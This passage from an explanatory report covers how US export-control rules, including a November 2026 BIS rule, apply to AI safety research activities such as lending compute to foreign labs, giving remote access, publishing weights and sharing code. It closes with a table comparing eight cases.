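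Earlier in 2026, BIS told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using their existing chips for the time being, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. Operators that already supply more than the threshold to covered customers now have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue doing so.

A loan of computing power below the threshold is still subject to the other rules. If the American laboratory knows that its partner will use 64 chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, section 744.6 and the May 2025 guidance apply. If the partner is on the Entity List, the laboratory may also need a licence for any unpublished software it sends with the login.

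The November rule also affects partners who want their own chips. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. A Singaporean university that wants to build its own cluster for safety tests may now have to wait for BIS to approve a licence, though it can still rent computing power.

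### The eight cases compared

| Activity | Deciding rule | Result | Certainty | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post a paper with code | Published information | No licence | Very high | It contains technical data on a listed weapon |
| Publish weights | Published information | No licence, whatever the model's size | High | Recipients may not pass the weights on |
| Send closed weights to a British institute | No list entry since the repeal | No licence | Fairly high | A BIS letter names the model |
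| Show unpublished safety code to a Chinese postdoc | Deemed exports | Usually no licence | High for ordinary tests | The code falls under a list entry, as some hacking tools do |
| Give a foreign researcher remote access | BIS's cloud opinions | Usually no licence | Moderate | The answers contain controlled information |
| Send biological-risk results abroad | Controls on the content | Scores can go; answers may need a licence | Low for answers | An expert finds nothing controlled in the answers |
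| Join a military project with a publication veto | Loss of the research exemption | Classify the work before foreign staff see it | High on the exemption, low on the licence | The sponsor gives up its veto |
| Lend computing time to a Chinese laboratory | November 2026 rule | No licence for a small loan | High for small loans | The loan exceeds about 760 H100s in a foreign data centre |
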